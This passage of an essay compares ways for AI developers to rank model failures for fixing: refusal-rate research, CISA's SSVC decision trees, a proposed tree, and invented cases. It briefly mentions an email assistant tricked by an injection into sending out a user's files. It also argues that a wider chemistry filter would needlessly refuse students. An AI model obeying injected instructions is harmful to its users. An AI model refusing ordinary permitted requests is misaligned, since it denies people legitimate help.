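They inferred this probability rather than measuring it. They assumed that people are less likely to do difficult things, and based difficulty on the expertise, equipment, time and lawbreaking that the act would require. An AI model, gpt-oss-120b, rated each request for severity and difficulty on five-point scales, and people checked a sample of the difficulty ratings.

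Chen and colleagues compared four standard sets of harmful test questions with harmful requests from two large collections of real chatbot conversations. The real requests were mostly for things that are easy to do. Their average difficulty was 1.35 in one collection and 1.13 in the other, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the test sets. Developers who rely on these tests may therefore be preparing for rarer and more elaborate crimes than people usually ask about.

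The main result is that models are more reliable at refusing to help with harms that are difficult to carry out than with easy ones. Among requests with a severity of 3, one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models complied with 34% in the easiest category and none in the hardest. Chen and colleagues call this "inverse risk calibration" because, when two acts are equally severe, the easier one is more likely to happen and so deserves the stronger refusal.

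They also looked for the cause inside a small Llama model. Its internal signal for refusal became stronger as severity rose but did not rise steadily with difficulty. The signal marked about 80% of the hardest requests for refusal, just over 40% of the middle ones, and more than 60% of the easiest. This supports their view that the model doesn't track difficulty, but it fits less well with the finding that models are weakest on the easiest requests.

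The score's biggest weakness is that it has no baseline. Chen and colleagues' diagram places a random stabbing among the most dangerous requests because the harm is severe and easy to cause. But nobody needs a chatbot's help to stab someone, so a refusal prevents almost nothing. Subtracting the probability that the user would have done the same harm without the answer would fix this and turn the score into a measure of uplift.

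Ease is also a poor guide to how often people do something. Most people could easily commit many crimes but have no wish to. Multiplying two five-point scales gives odd results too. The virology technique in case D might rate 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, and the rude chatbot in case A might rate 1 and 5, so both would score 5.

### SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) avoids this arithmetic. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues designed it at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) after the same group had criticised CVSS, and they describe it in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2019). Cert-IST's *SSVC* (2021) explains that SSVC is a process that ends in a decision, whereas CVSS produces a number that someone can use in making one.

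CISA (2022) published its own version. An analyst answers four questions about a flaw:

- **Exploitation:** is there no sign of an attack, a public demonstration, or confirmed use by attackers?
- **Automation:** can attackers reliably automate the attack?
- **Technical impact:** does it give partial or total control of the software?
- **Mission and well-being:** is the effect on essential services and the public low, medium or high?

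The 36 possible combinations lead to four outcomes. "Track" and "Track*" both mean repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer watching for "Track*". "Attend" means repairing it sooner, and "Act" means repairing it as soon as possible. For example, the outcome is Track* if attackers could automate an attack that gives total control, the effect on the public is medium, and a demonstration has been published. It becomes Act once there is reliable evidence that attackers are using the attack.

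Only four of the 36 combinations lead to Act, and all four require confirmed use. Requiring confirmed use is reasonable for most software flaws, because organisations have far more of them than they can repair at once. But it is a poor rule for a failure that could help someone start an epidemic, since the first confirmed use might be the one that starts it.

CISA also gives analysts no "unknown" option. They have to choose the most reasonable answer based on past events, which is harder for AI failures because they have so little history.

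The outcome of CISA's tree does not depend on whether a fix exists. Under CJS, Anthropic lets graders raise the level if no fix is near. Under the priority rule, work on a fix gets lower priority if no good fix is available. All three make sense if the developer decides how urgently to respond separately from which response to choose.

Organisations can write their own decision trees. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* advises keeping them small, because analysts otherwise spend time collecting facts that don't affect the outcome. A tree with four outcomes may be too big if it has more than 60 combinations of answers. Two organisations can also use the same questions but assign different outcomes to the answers, because one is willing to accept more risk. They can then see exactly which combinations they disagree on, which is difficult with a weighted score.

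### A tree for model failures

The decision tree below is a sketch for AI developers. The rater answers the questions in order and stops if an answer leads to "today". If none does, the most urgent outcome reached applies.

| Question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Is someone already using the failure to do serious harm? | Yes: today |
| Could it help an attacker do catastrophic harm that he could not do otherwise? | Yes, and the technique is public: today. Yes, but it is secret: this week |
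| Can an attacker use it to take data or control actions in a deployed system? | Yes: this week |
| Does it harm ordinary users when there is no attacker? | Yes, and the injuries could be serious: today. Yes, but the losses are small: this month |

If every answer is no, the developer defers fixing the failure. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* stresses that "defer" means not acting for now, rather than never acting.

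This tree also has 36 combinations. The second question keeps the developer from waiting for a first attack, and the last one covers failures that uplift misses. The tree has no question about embarrassment. A developer could add one, but should first check whether an embarrassing failure is also a sign of a problem the other questions cover.

This tree needs a trial, like the original SSVC trees, which Spring and colleagues offered as a hypothesis for others to test. A developer could have several raters apply it to the same 50 old reports and see how often they agree on the outcome.

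### Ranking the four test cases

The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10, and follow the rankings from earlier sections.

| Invented case | Uplift | Embarrassment | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Rude airline chatbot | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| B. Library-book chemistry | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| C. Email assistant leaks files | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| D. Virology technique, one team | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The order of fixes under a weighted sum depends on the weights. If uplift counts for 50%, embarrassment for 10% and exploitability for 40%, case C scores 6.4, case D 5.0, case A 2.4 and case B 1.7. With equal weights, case A scores 4.0 and case D 3.7, so the developer would deal with case A, a swearing chatbot, before case D, a technique that could help start an epidemic.

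Following the tree, the developer fixes case C "today" because an attacker has already taken someone's files. The developer fixes case D "this week" and defers cases A and B.

The priority rule also needs the cost of each fix. These figures, also invented, cover six months.

| Invented case | Fix | Harm averted | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Add a line to the chatbot's instructions | $20,000 | $500 | 40 |
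| B | Widen the chemistry filter | $1,000 | $50,000 | 0.02 |
| C | Ask the user before sending any mail | $2 million | $80,000 | 25 |
| D | Train a new classifier | $9 million | $600,000 | 15 |

The figure for case D assumes that the technique has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack costing $100 billion, and that a classifier removes 90% of that risk.

The next table compares all the methods, then shows what changes if someone posts the virology technique on a public forum. Case D's scores rise to 9 for embarrassment and 8 for exploitability, and an attack becomes ten times as likely.

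| Method | Technique secret | Technique public |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift alone | D, C, A = B | D, C, A = B |
| Embarrassment alone | A, B, C, D | D, A, B, C |
| Exploitability alone | C, A, B, D | C, D, A, B |
| Weighted sum, 50/10/40 | C, D, A, B | D, C, A, B |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | C, A, D, B | D, C, A, B |
| Tree | C, D, A = B | C = D, A = B |
| Harm averted ÷ cost | A, C, D, B | D, A, C, B |

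Case D has the least stable ranking. It moves up in every row except uplift alone, where it was already first, while the order of the other three cases never changes. Case B ranks last or ties for last in every method that combines several considerations, so a developer can safely leave it.

The tree depends heavily on a different fact, which is whether the email leak happened outside a researcher's test. If it had happened only in a test, the tree would give case C "this week", the same result as case D. Neither weighted sum would change, because the flaw would be just as easy to exploit.

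The priority rule is the most sensitive to guesswork, because nobody can estimate the chance of an attack like the one in case D to within a factor of ten. If that chance were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, case D's priority would be 150 and it would come first even while the technique was secret. At 1 in 100,000, its priority would be 1.5 and the classifier would barely be worth building.

### What each side would reply

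People who rate by uplift would say this uncertainty is a reason to fix case D early, because the developer wastes $600,000 if the guess is too high, but many people could die if it is too low. These raters would also reject any weighting in which a high embarrassment score can make up for zero uplift. The tree meets this objection because no amount of embarrassment can move a failure ahead of one that could help cause a catastrophe.

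A security engineer would start with case C. The flaw is confirmed, the victim is real, and asking the user before sending mail should also stop similar thefts by undiscovered injections. The engineer can test that fix the same day, while the developer may never know whether the virology classifier prevented anything. These are strong reasons to fix case C first but weaker reasons to delay case D, since the two fixes probably need different specialists.

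Case A gives the defenders of embarrassment their best argument. It comes first under the priority rule because the fix takes an hour. If the same engineer is needed for case D, that hour delays the virology classifier, which averts $9 million over about 180 days, or $50,000 a day. An hour of an eight-hour day is therefore worth about $6,250. Fixing the chatbot is worth $20,000, which justifies delaying the classifier by up to about three hours. If the airline's own web team can add the line, the fix doesn't delay the classifier.

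So a developer should fix an embarrassing but harmless failure when the fix is quick and doesn't block honest requests. The fix for Case B, a wider chemistry filter, fails that test. It might spare the developer an awkward headline, but it would turn away students every day to hide facts they can find in a library.
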